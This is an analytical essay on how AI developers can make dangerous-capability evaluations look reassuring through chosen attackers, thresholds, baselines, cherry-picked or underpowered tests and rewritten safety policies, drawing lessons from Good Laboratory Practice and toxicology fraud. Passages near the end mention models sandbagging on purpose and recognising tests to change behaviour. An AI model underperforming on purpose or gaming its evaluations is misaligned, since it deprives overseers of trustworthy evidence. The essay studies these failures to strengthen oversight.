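Suppose Fernhill replaces the criminal gang in its threat model with a foreign intelligence service. It can then show that its AI model would add little, since the service has its own experts, and it never has to work out what the model would do for a gang. The change also looks more cautious, because an intelligence service could do far more damage than a gang.

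STREAM requires the report to name the attacker, which makes the developer's choice of attacker visible, but readers have to notice who is missing. The EU Code requires every signatory to examine the same four risks, which prevents the crudest version of this selection, leaving out a whole type of harm.

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion, and had a process for finding "unknown unknowns". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three and drops persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's reasons, which did not convince him: persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. An EU signatory would still have to examine harmful manipulation.

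### Tasks the model will fail

In another hypothetical version, Fernhill asks its model to take over a hospital network from start to finish without human help. The model fails, and Fernhill reports that the model cannot carry out such an attack. But a gang has people who need help only with the step they can't do themselves, so failing at the whole attack shows little about whether the model could help them. STREAM exposes this weakness too, because it requires Fernhill to explain why a low score would show that the model lacks the skill, but it doesn't stop Fernhill from giving a bad explanation.

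A time limit can also make a task too hard. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a test in which models design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Models had two hours of tool use, about as long as people had for the same test. Opus 4.8 fell short of the lower of two marks for "notable" design ability. Anthropic also ran a version with eight earlier attempts to learn from and up to 24 hours of tool use, which helped Opus 4.8. No human had taken the test that way, so the longer version had no mark to exceed. The two-hour limit makes the comparison with people fair, but an attacker could take longer.

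### Experts who are too good

Fernhill could not rule out the hacking skill because its model's range, 32 to 51, just reached the professionals' average of 50. If Fernhill had instead hired winners of hacking competitions, and they had averaged 70, it could have ruled out the skill with the same result. STREAM exposes this trick fairly well, because the report must describe the experts and how the developer recruited them, so a reader can question why a gang would need a champion's skill.

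An elite baseline is appropriate when the threat is a model that replaces rare specialists, as in the RNA test. For that test, Anthropic used the scores of 57 people from the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and set one threshold at their 75th percentile and the other at the best person's score. For a virology test, which concerns people with only basic training, Anthropic used the experts' average of 22.1%, and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. A developer that used the best person's score as the threshold for both threats could make its model look safer even if the model's answers stayed the same.

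### A threshold the model won't reach

Suppose Fernhill tries a few excerpts informally and sees its model solve about four in ten. Fernhill then sets the threshold for concern at 55% and runs the official test. It can truthfully report that it set the threshold before running the test. STREAM catches a developer that admits to choosing the threshold after the run, but not one that already knew roughly what the score would be from a pilot or an earlier model.

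The position of a threshold can matter even if nobody has moved it. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. To reach the lower threshold, a model must succeed with all ten pathogens in the test, each against at least one screening method. To reach the higher one, it must get a single pathogen past every method. Opus 4.8 succeeded with seven pathogens, short of the lower threshold, although an attacker needs only one. Anthropic had used the test before and did not modify it for this model, so there is no sign that it set the threshold to fit the result. Readers can question this threshold only because Anthropic publishes it.

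### Five tests, one report

Suppose Fernhill's model really can find the flaws, and five teams each propose a good test. Each test has a 20% chance of missing the ability, perhaps because of an unlucky choice of tasks. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five detect it is 0.8⁵, so the chance that at least one misses it is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

Fernhill could run all five and publish the one that found nothing. That test might be flawless, and every sentence about it true.

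A reassuring result is weaker evidence when the developer has selected it from several. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and these tests never raise a false alarm. A reassuring result from a single test that Fernhill committed to in advance should lower the regulator's estimate to 17%. If Fernhill picked the most reassuring of five results, the estimate should fall only to 40%.

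In practice the tests would not be independent, since the same staff may use the same prompts and software for all of them. Suppose a shared fault, such as a broken tool, makes all five miss the ability 10% of the time, and otherwise each misses it one time in nine. Each test still misses it 20% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one does so is now

$$0.1+0.9\left(1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^5\right)\approx 0.50$$

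If the tests always agreed, the figure would be 20%, and Fernhill would gain nothing by choosing among them.

Requiring developers to report every run exposes the trick, because readers would see the alarming results beside the reassuring one. But even a full record is less informative when the tests are correlated. If five independent tests all found nothing, the regulator could be reassured, since all five would miss a dangerous capability only about three times in 10,000. With the shared fault, all five would miss it one time in ten.

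STREAM mostly misses this kind of selection because its criteria apply to each test in the report, and none covers tests the developer left out. Developers must give a test's results under other major conditions or state that they tried none. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking, but it covers only variations on a test already in the report. The EU Code forbids such selection by requiring signatories to report all relevant results, but officials can enforce that only if they learn that the other tests exist.

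This kind of selection is documented for ordinary benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that companies had sometimes tested several variants of a model to overfit particular benchmarks and get high scores. On tests of dangerous capabilities, developers usually have an incentive to get low scores instead, which they raise as a future concern.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 shows why complete reporting matters. The model scored 0.77 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 counts as notable. Anthropic published both scores, but if it had published only the first, readers would have seen a model below the threshold. Anthropic also added two new ways of scoring the RNA test. These changed how its models ranked, but it kept applying its thresholds to scores from the old method.

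### What a log of runs can't catch

A developer can also get the result it wants by choosing a single test that probably won't find anything. Suppose Fernhill promises to raise its risk level if the new model scores significantly higher than the old one, by the usual 95% standard, and that the old model can actually solve 40% of such tasks and the new one 55%. If Fernhill gives each model 400 tasks, it will miss the improvement about 1% of the time. With 50 tasks each, it will miss the improvement 67% of the time, as often as if it had picked the result it wanted from five good tests, even though its log would contain only one test, run once and reported in full.

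A statistician could spot the problem from the number of tasks, which STREAM requires developers to report. Other insensitive designs are harder to spot. The easier form of the virology test had nothing obviously wrong with it, yet o3's improvement over o1 didn't show up in its results. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder form after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI therefore probably wasn't hiding anything, but the record would look the same for a company that was.

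One remedy is a positive control, a case where the ability is known to be present. Fernhill could first run its test on two older models of clearly different skill. If the 50 tasks don't show a significant difference between them, a finding of "no significant difference" for the new model means very little.

### Changing what the result means

If a model crosses a threshold anyway, the developer can decide that the test was too easy or that the threshold was only a warning. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records an early dispute of this kind over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets the company's thresholds. The accusation was that the test report for Claude 3 Opus had treated a threshold for stronger safeguards as a mere "yellow line", and one reply was that only the terminology differed.

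STREAM exposes this if the developer stated concretely beforehand what would change its mind. It still lets the developer change its interpretation after pre-registration, as long as the developer acknowledges the change.

A developer can also rewrite its policy. Stelling and colleagues tracked changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complaining that OpenAI's framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training.

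| Developer | Before | After | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion tracked; fine-tuned models tested | Neither required | Persuasion outside its definition of severe harm |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams would test safeguards | Outside teams may see unredacted publications | None clear |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI research threshold with an example figure, twice the 2020–2024 pace; two cyber thresholds with numbers | "Historical rates", no figure; one cyber threshold | None clear |
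| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would pause if safeguards fell short, whatever competitors did | Strictest measures became recommendations for the industry | Long public explanation |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Upper biology threshold: significant help to expert-backed teams | Replacing rare specialists | "Clarification" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI research threshold unclear if AI speeds up research but overall progress stays steady | Not crossed in that case | Steady progress may simply continue |

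Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may write weaker promises and keep the same practices, or may have learned that its old promises were badly designed. Outsiders can't tell which without a changelog and reasons. Not every change weakened a policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new version clearer and credits it with covering risks from misaligned models inside the company, which the old one barely mentioned. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to admit constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

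Anthropic's May revision is the most instructive case because the card for Opus 4.8, the first under the new wording, prints both versions side by side. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to reach, which makes the change a revision. That is right about the help a model must give, but the threshold is easier to reach on potential damage, because the old wording required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 and the new wording includes damage comparable to it.

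*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects more precisely that a model that falls short of the new threshold might still reach the old one. Anthropic states only the reverse, that its past arguments for models falling short of the old threshold would also work for the new one. It does have a partial answer, since it judged the earlier Claude Mythos Preview under the old wording and considers Opus 4.8 less capable.

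That comparison is important because Anthropic also used it to justify running only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming or human uplift trials. Yet Opus 4.8 outscored Mythos Preview on parts of two biology tests, slightly on one (0.786 against 0.768) and by far more on one criterion of the DNA screening test (0.457 against 0.088).

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. In April, it specified that AI must double the rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity, and in July it excluded the case of steady progress. Both revisions resolved an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to cross. This doesn't establish a motive, since Anthropic describes the threshold as difficult to define and published each change. But STREAM covers one model report at a time, so a developer could earn full marks on every report while repeatedly raising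 its thresholds.

### Countermeasures and their costs

| Weakness | Countermeasure | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient attacker, tasks or experts | Outside reviewers approve them before testing | Scarce experts, delay, access to secrets | Mistakes the reviewers share |
| Threshold set after a pilot | Pre-registration with an outside body, including pilots | Paperwork and amendments | Knowledge from earlier models |
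| Unreported tests | A registry that numbers each run before it starts | Sorting real tests from debugging | Runs outside the registered system |
| Insensitive design | Positive control | Extra runs | Abilities that no available model has |
| Misleading account of a run | Random transcripts, drawn by an outsider | Reading time, security | Rare events |
| Rewritten threshold | Results under both old and new wording | Little | Honest disagreement about either |

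Reviewers could do the most good, because they can reject a bad design before it produces a number, but they would also need the most from the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. It proposes three levels of access, from ordinary use of the model with minimal information to full access to its internals with comprehensive information. A reviewer could judge Fernhill's choice of attacker from documents alone, but would probably need to try the model to judge whether the tasks are sensitive enough.

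A registry would take less work, since testing software already keeps logs. But staff start many runs just to look for bugs. Fernhill could label those runs as debugging, but it would have to do so before seeing the score. Otherwise, it could use the label to dismiss unwelcome results. A company determined to cheat could still test on an unregistered machine, but it would need its staff to keep quiet. Anthropic's policy makes that harder by requiring Anthropic to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees.

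Random transcripts help only if there are enough of them and someone other than the developer draws them. If a model refused 10 of 100 questions, an official would need to read 25 transcripts, five times the EU Code's minimum, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. A developer that drew its own five could keep redrawing until the sample contained no refusals.

Pre-registration has drawn the most serious objection, which is that a good judgment of risk weighs many kinds of evidence and nobody can fix it in advance. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy change log that it had already replaced the autonomy tasks named in its first policy with ones it considered better, although that policy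 could be read as requiring an amendment first.

Anthropic (2026) added, in explaining its February 2026 rewrite, that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

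This is a good argument against letting one preset score decide whether to release a model, but a weaker one against writing down expectations. Fernhill could register which evidence it will gather, who will weigh it, and what it would conclude from a few plausible patterns of results. It could still depart from that plan if it explained why. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. They could do that more easily with a dated record of what the company believed before it saw the scores.

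## What does Good Laboratory Practice show about regulating conduct alone?

Since 1978, toxicologists have worked under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a procedural standard with the force of law. It sets detailed rules for how laboratories plan, run, record and archive the safety studies that companies submit to regulators, but it doesn't specify which tests to run. This makes it the closest precedent for a procedural standard in AI.

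### The fraud behind the rules

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the US. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of those done by private US laboratories. Manufacturers paid it to test, for example, whether rats developed tumors after eating a chemical for two years.

Former staff later said that wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones. They also said that some dead animals rotted until there was no tissue left to examine, and that staff replaced others with live animals without recording it. Where nobody had weighed the rats, a manager made up the weights. He had come to IBT from Monsanto, its largest customer, and later went back to Monsanto as toxicology manager.

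A Monsanto manager also got IBT to change a conclusion. IBT's 1975 draft report described one of the company's PCBs, a group of industrial insulating chemicals, as "slightly tumorigenic". At the manager's request, IBT changed this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found inconsistent data in an IBT study in 1976. According to Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then made 235 chemical companies re-examine more than 4,000 of IBT's tests, and the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the US. The FDA issued the first GLP rules in 1978. The EPA issued similar ones in 1983, the year a court convicted three of the men responsible for the fraud.

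### What a laboratory has to do

Under GLP, one scientist, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. Before it starts, the director approves a written protocol that sets out the purpose, animals, doses and measurements. Later changes to the protocol need a written amendment, and staff must record any accidental departures from it. Routine jobs such as weighing animals have their own written procedures, and the laboratory records who has been trained in them.

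A quality assurance unit, whose members don't work on the study, inspects it in progress and checks the final report against the raw data. The laboratory then archives the data and samples. Government inspectors visit the laboratory and audit some of its studies.

These records should let an outsider reconstruct the study. Suppose a report gives the average weight of 30 male rats in week 40. An auditor can ask for the 30 individual weights, then for the name of the technician who took them, the calibration record for the scale and the notes on any animal that had died by then. IBT could not have produced the individual weights. To invent a weight today, a laboratory has to forge several records that agree with one another.

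GLP offers less protection against a change like the one Monsanto requested. An official with access to the archive could count the tumors and dispute the wording, but that requires scientific judgment, which GLP inspectors leave to others. The OECD's *Guidance for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* tells the agencies that receive studies how to check compliance and expressly excludes scientific evaluation of the data. An inspector can therefore confirm that a laboratory did what its records show, but another official has to decide whether the experiment was worth doing.

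### Why countries accept each other's studies

A chemical company can usually test a product in one country and use the study in dozens of others. This system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, saves money and spares a great many animals from testing. People often credit Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) for it, which suggests that a standard for how studies are conducted is enough to make their results acceptable abroad.

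The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, combines GLP with guidelines for the tests themselves. It adopted its own GLP principles in 1981 as an annex to the decision that created the system. Another annex contains the OECD Test Guidelines, and member countries must accept a study if it follows both. The guidelines are much closer to prescribed tests. Guidelines 404 and 405, for instance, set out how to test whether a substance irritates the skin or eyes of rabbits.

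A German official who receives a Japanese study therefore knows that the laboratory kept proper records and that it ran a test Germany already recognizes. Under a purely procedural standard for AI, the official would know only that the records were proper. Fernhill's test using code excerpts and its competitor's test using hospital networks could both be perfectly documented, and a foreign regulator would still have to decide whether either test was any good.

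Toxicologists put a lot of work into each guideline. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009) describes the process for a new type of study. One laboratory first works out how the details of the protocol affect the results. Government, industry and contract laboratories then run the protocol on chemicals whose effects are already known, with some of the chemicals coded so that staff can't identify them. The results go out for comment with a draft of the guideline. Seventeen laboratories took part in one such trial, for a test of hormonal effects.

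### The dispute over bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical in some plastic bottles and food can linings, and it weakly imitates the hormone estrogen. By 2008, the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had judged it safe at the levels people usually consume. They relied mainly on two large, industry-funded GLP studies, one in rats and one in mice, both led by Rochelle Tyl of the research institute RTI International. Hundreds of academic studies had reported harm at low doses, but the agencies gave them much less weight, mainly because those studies did not follow GLP.

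Myers and colleagues, a group of about three dozen scientists, objected that GLP does not cover the quality of a study's design or the sensitivity of its measurements. They argued that the rat study followed GLP but used an unsuitable strain of rat. According to earlier critics, that strain showed the relevant effects only at 50 micrograms or more of a potent estrogenic drug per kilogram of body weight per day. Women who take the same drug in contraceptive pills get about 0.3 micrograms. If the rats respond to a strong estrogen only at high doses, their lack of response to a weak one is poor evidence that the weak one is safe.

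#### When the positive control fails

Scientists can check for this problem with a positive control, by giving some of the animals a substance known to have the effect. Two earlier industry studies of BPA in mice used the estrogenic drug DES as a positive control, and it had no effect on anything they measured. Myers and colleagues and a US government panel both concluded that the experiments had failed, and the panel refused to use them.

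Tyl interpreted the same result differently. The researchers had used a very low dose of DES on the recommendation of Frederick vom Saal, a leading critic whose laboratory had reported that low doses of BPA enlarged the prostate in mice. Tyl argued that nobody had replicated the effect of DES at that dose. If the effect isn't real, we can't judge the test by its failure to find it. But Myers and colleagues had already cited an independent study that confirmed the effects of estrogenic chemicals on the mouse prostate. A positive control can settle a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand that the effect is real.

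#### How sensitive was the mouse study?

Tyl's mouse study had a positive control that worked. Mice that ate about 100 micrograms of estradiol, a natural estrogen, per kilogram per day showed clear effects. Myers and colleagues thought that this dose was far too high, because earlier studies had typically found BPA to be about 1,000 times weaker than estradiol. A test that needs 100 micrograms of estradiol to show an effect should therefore need

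$$100\ \mu\text{g}\times 1{,}000 = 100\ \text{mg}$$

of BPA. The study used six doses of BPA, from 0.003 to 600 milligrams, and only the highest was above 100. On this reasoning, the other five could not have shown an effect whether or not BPA was harmful.

Tyl answered that she had chosen the estradiol dose because it produced the fullest range of effects, and that a tenth of that dose had increased the weight of the uterus in young mice. That lowers the detection limit to about 10 milligrams of BPA. The study's 50-milligram dose, which caused no reproductive harm, then becomes informative. But the four lowest doses, including those closest to human exposure, are still below the limit.

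The calculation depends on the factor of 1,000, which may not hold for BPA in food. Tyl pointed out that the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of the BPA an animal swallows, while many of the academic studies injected or implanted it. If swallowed BPA is even weaker than the critics assumed, the test was less able to detect an effect, but there is also less reason to expect one.

Tyl argued more broadly that guideline studies don't need a positive control, because scientists have already validated the design and the measurements. Critics noted that some of those measurements, such as organ weights, dated from the 1950s. Tyl replied that laboratories still use them because they are sensitive and validated, and that the guidelines add new measurements once they have been validated in the same way.

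#### What does GLP add?

Five US industry associations also replied, in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that regulators should not exclude a study just because it didn't follow GLP. But they thought GLP studies deserved greater weight because an agency can inspect all the raw data and recalculate the results, whereas journal reviewers usually see only a summary.

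This is a good reason to trust the numbers in a GLP study. But to defend the relevance and sensitivity of the test, Becker and colleagues relied on the trials in which laboratories around the world had validated the standard methods. Tyl credited GLP with verifying that a study's design is valid, but the validation she described in detail also came from the guidelines. Both defenses are therefore weaker for a standard that covers conduct alone.

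The critics' next replies concerned the records. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, pointed out that untreated mice in Tyl's study had prostates averaging over 72 milligrams, compared with 46 in an earlier study at the same institute. They suggested that a fire about three years before the experiment might have contributed. Burning polycarbonate had released BPA into the laboratory, so the untreated mice might have been exposed to it. Tyl had attributed the heavier prostates to the animals' age and found no sign of poor dissection or unusual disease.

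The mice's age was itself in doubt. *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010) listed three different ages: about 14 weeks in the original paper, 24 weeks in Tyl's statement to an FDA hearing, and 18 weeks in a table in her reply. Tyl later corrected another entry in that table. The archive should settle the question, since it ought to contain every mouse's birth and death dates. vom Saal and Myers asked for experts to review the original data. GLP had made that review possible, but most readers had only the published paper, which gave the wrong age.

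#### What happened next

The US government then tried to bring the two sides together in a joint project called CLARITY-BPA. An FDA laboratory ran a large rat study under GLP, with an estrogenic drug as a positive control, and academic groups examined animals from the same experiment using their own methods. When the main results came out in 2018, the FDA saw minimal effects, but several of the academics thought the combined results showed harm at the lowest dose. Although the two sides had the same rats and well-kept records, they still disagreed about which measurements counted.

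In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. It based the new limit on a change in immune cells in mice, which the standard reproductive studies had not measured. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disagreed and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher.

The new limit shows how much can depend on what a study measures. For years, regulators had treated compliance with GLP as a reason to prefer studies that could not have found the effect EFSA now considers most important. The limit doesn't prove that the early critics were right about prostates or any other particular effect.

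### Can inspectors catch a dishonest laboratory?

A German case from 2019 suggests that GLP has limits even against fraud, the problem it was designed for.

The Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT), a contract laboratory headquartered in Hamburg, had held GLP status at its Mienenbüttel site for more than ten years. In September 2019, inspectors audited six of LPT's studies, including one that EFSA had selected, and found no relevant deviations. The government of Lower Saxony reported these findings in *Welche Studien zu Pestiziden wurden vom Tierversuchslabor LPT in Mienenbüttel durchgeführt?* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2020), its answer to a question in the state parliament.

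A few weeks later, German television broadcast footage that an animal welfare activist had taken while working undercover at the laboratory. The activist also reported that staff had manipulated a drug study. Former employees then came forward, and one said on camera that she had forged documents and had been told to improve results that did not meet expectations. *Dangerous Confidence in “Good Laboratory Practice”*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against industry influence, reports that the allegations go back to 2005.

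These allegations were still unproven in March 2020. The local district had withdrawn LPT's permission to keep animals for experiments, but the prosecutors in Stade were investigating only breaches of animal welfare law. Cruelty Free International's *LPT laboratory allowed to reopen* reports that one of the company's sites later resumed work after a court ruling. The GLP inspectors had asked for more documents and ordered further audits, but only after outsiders had raised concerns.

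Six audits are too few to find occasional fraud. Suppose a laboratory has tampered with 5% of its studies and an auditor always recognizes tampering. The chance that six randomly chosen studies are all clean is

$$0.95^6\approx 0.74$$

and the inspectors would have to audit 59 studies for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. In practice they would need more, because an auditor mainly compares the report with the raw data. If a technician writes down a false weight in the first place, the two will match.

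The inspection schedule also gives laboratories time to prepare. German laboratories must apply for an inspection every three years, and they lose their status if they don't.

The authorities still had some grounds for confidence. BfR's *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020) accepted that falsification under GLP cannot be ruled out, but said it takes "high effort and criminal energy". The institute also reported that European regulators had considered 24 of LPT's studies, along with more than 900 other studies and publications, when they assessed the weedkiller glyphosate. None of the 24 tested whether long-term exposure causes cancer, the main public concern, and BfR saw no reason to change the overall assessment. According to Ctgb's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), the officials in charge of the next glyphosate review promised to reject LPT's studies if fraud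 was proven.

That safeguard depended on many studies from different laboratories. A regulator assessing a new AI model may have only the developer's tests and perhaps one or two from outside.

### Which of the rules would work for AI?

Most of GLP's requirements have an obvious counterpart in a dangerous capability assessment.

| Requirement | In a toxicology laboratory | In a capability assessment |
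|---|---|---|
| Study director | One scientist answers for the whole study | One named employee answers for the test and its report |
| Protocol | Animals, doses and measurements, with dated changes | Model version, tools, token limits and scoring, with dated changes |
| Quality assurance | Colleagues outside the study check the report against the raw data | Colleagues outside the test team recalculate the score from the transcripts |
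| Archive | Measurements, samples and tissue slides | Transcripts, code, grades and the model itself |
| Inspection | Officials audit a few complete studies | Officials pick results and trace them back to individual runs |

Some of this should be easier for AI. Testing software can log every step automatically, and a developer that keeps a copy of the model can test it again, whereas a laboratory can't retest an animal that has died. Retesting requires the archive to include the model, because a transcript shows only what the model did under the original conditions.

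Researchers have already written similar rules for experiments with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends written procedures, examples of what counts as breaking the protocol, preregistered rules for excluding participants, and a timestamped log of every decision about data quality. Suppose Fernhill runs an uplift study and drops eight participants because they finished suspiciously fast. If all eight had access to the model and did well, dropping them would make the model look less useful. A reader could check the preregistered rule and the log to see whether Fernhill had decided to exclude fast finishers before it knew who they were.

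Cryptography might offer a safeguard against invented results that GLP never had. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could prove that a private model had completed a specified test and achieved the stated score, without showing anyone the model. This would rule out invented scores like IBT's invented weights. But the proof would be equally valid if the test was too insensitive to detect a dangerous capability, as a toxicity study can be when it uses an insensitive rat.

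### What would a positive control look like?

The bisphenol A dispute suggests that an AI standard should require developers to run a positive control before reporting that a model lacks a dangerous ability. GLP does not require positive controls.

The simplest version checks that the test works at all. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how the maintainers of a public collection of AI tests read logs to confirm that leading models or humans can complete the tasks. This catches broken tools that would make every model look incapable. If Fernhill's grading software rejected all answers longer than a page, even a professional security tester would score badly, and Fernhill would know the test was at fault.

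A harder version of the positive control measures the test's sensitivity. If Fernhill gave its 100 code excerpts to the winner of a hacking competition, who found 90 of the flaws, the result would show only that the test can detect extraordinary skill. Myers and colleagues had the same objection to the dose of estradiol in the mouse study. Fernhill needs a weak positive control, someone with just enough skill to be useful to the gang.

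Suppose Fernhill recruits ten freelancers of the kind a gang might hire and confirms their skill by having each break into a mock hospital network. They then average only 35 on the excerpts. A model that scored 38, with a range of 29 to 48, would pass under Fernhill's rule because the whole range is below the professionals' 50, even though it scored slightly higher than the freelancers, who had all completed the break-in. Fernhill would learn from this positive control that its threshold was too high.

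Other models can also serve as positive controls. A downloadable model with a known skill is convenient because several developers can use the same copy, much as they could share anchor tasks. Or a developer could train a copy of its own model in the skill and check whether the score rises. But training doesn't always produce the skill, as Wallace and colleagues found with gpt-oss and laboratory protocols. It may also teach the copy to answer one kind of question without making it much more useful to an attacker.

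The same approach can test methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. The two underperforming models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game were in effect positive controls. The team looking for them missed one, so a developer that used the same methods and found no sandbagging would have only weak evidence that there was none.

Tests also need negative controls, which are cases where the ability is known to be absent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences by using simple features such as their length. The same test could then measure biological skill in one model and trivial pattern-matching in another. To check, a developer can make all the sequences the same length and see whether the score falls sharply. Without this check, a program with no biological skill could appear dangerous, and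 the developer would have good reason to dismiss the next alarming score.

For the worst harms, nobody can run a true positive control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that testers can't watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with AI. They must use substitute tasks, such as a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. A positive control can show that the substitute detects knowledge of pathogens, but not that this knowledge is what an amateur lacks. Toxicologists face a similar problem because they test rats to protect people, but they can give the rats the actual chemical.

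### Where the comparison breaks down

A sound study of BPA from 1978 would still be relevant today, because the molecule hasn't changed. But a developer can change its AI model every few weeks, and Google DeepMind's paper acknowledges that developers can't run their evaluations constantly. Inspections every three years would also be far too infrequent, because tests can saturate as quickly as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. An inspector could approve a laboratory's methods and return long after they had stopped measuring anything.

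Rats also don't recognize an experiment and change their behavior to get through it. GLP has no rules for a test subject that might.

Another difference is that chemical companies often pay an outside laboratory to run their tests, while AI developers do much of the testing themselves. The IBT case shows that an outside laboratory isn't necessarily independent, but at least two sets of files existed, and investigators later found evidence in both. When a developer tests its own model, its quality assurance unit reports to the same executives who want to release the model.

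GLP also depends on a large inspection system that AI doesn't have. BfR's *Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* reports almost 2,000 inspections since August 1990, or about 55 a year. Sixteen state authorities now monitor 146 test facilities. Under a European Union directive (2004), a member state that finds a laboratory's studies may be unreliable must inform the European Commission, which warns the other states, and any state can request an audit of a study done elsewhere in the EU. OECD countries also evaluate one another's inspection programs every ten years. The system is still developing, and EFSA's *Refining the methodology for verifying GLP studies* (2024) covers how to verify the GLP studies it receives. The EU's AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise, but it has only a small evaluation unit and no routine program of laboratory inspections to build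 on.

The most important gap is the lack of validated tests for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes evaluation as an immature science and says nobody yet knows how to create valid, reliable and comprehensive tests. When critics attacked the BPA studies, Tyl and the industry associations could cite guidelines that many laboratories had checked against known chemicals, whereas an AI developer can usually defend its test only with its own reasoning.

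AI testers could borrow the validation process without making any single test compulsory. A public institute could send five laboratories the same hacking test and six models under code names, some with hacking skill and some without. If all five laboratories correctly identified which models had the skill, developers who used the test could cite the trial, and developers who preferred their own test would have to show that it works equally well. The institute would need to work quickly. Congress ordered the EPA in 1996 to produce new tests for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 2000, but Myers and colleagues report that the agency did not announce a set until 2009, and they considered even those tests out of date.

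## When does documentation stop being evidence of good testing?

German inspectors found nothing seriously wrong with six studies at LPT. A few weeks later, a former employee said on television that she had forged documents there. Forgery takes effort and nerve, but a developer can fall into documentation theater much more easily, without writing anything false in its reports.

### Why paperwork drifts away from the work

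Most reviewers see a developer's report but not the testing behind it. If Fernhill wants a better mark, it can spend months on a study with human participants or pay a technical writer for a week to fill in the report's missing entries. The writer is far cheaper and may raise the mark by more. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes the general problem. If an employer can measure only one of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for that task draw effort away from the others.

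A complete report also becomes weaker evidence as everyone learns to write one. Suppose half of all developers test carefully. At first, 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones publish complete reports, so a reader who sees a complete report can be 80% confident that the developer was careful. A few years later consultants sell templates, and the shares are 95% and 90%. The reader's confidence should fall to

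$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 0.51$$

which is hardly better than a guess, although no report has gotten worse. The contents may still be useful, because an expert can read the section on elicitation and find it feeble. But a reviewer who only ticks off entries learns almost nothing.

### Power's auditors and Edelman's judges

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes the reviewer's side of this. In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't judge surgery or teaching, so they examined each organization's own system for controlling quality. Power calls this the "control of control". To be auditable, organizations then had to produce the records that such a check needs.

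Power thinks auditing can fail in two opposite ways. In *decoupling*, the organization keeps its auditors busy with paperwork that has little to do with its real work. This would happen at an AI company if a compliance team wrote the model reports and other people decided on releases without reading them. In *colonization*, the audit changes the real work for the worse, as when testers drop open-ended red-teaming because a question set is easier to document. Power also observes that scandals rarely discredit auditing and usually lead to demands for more of it.

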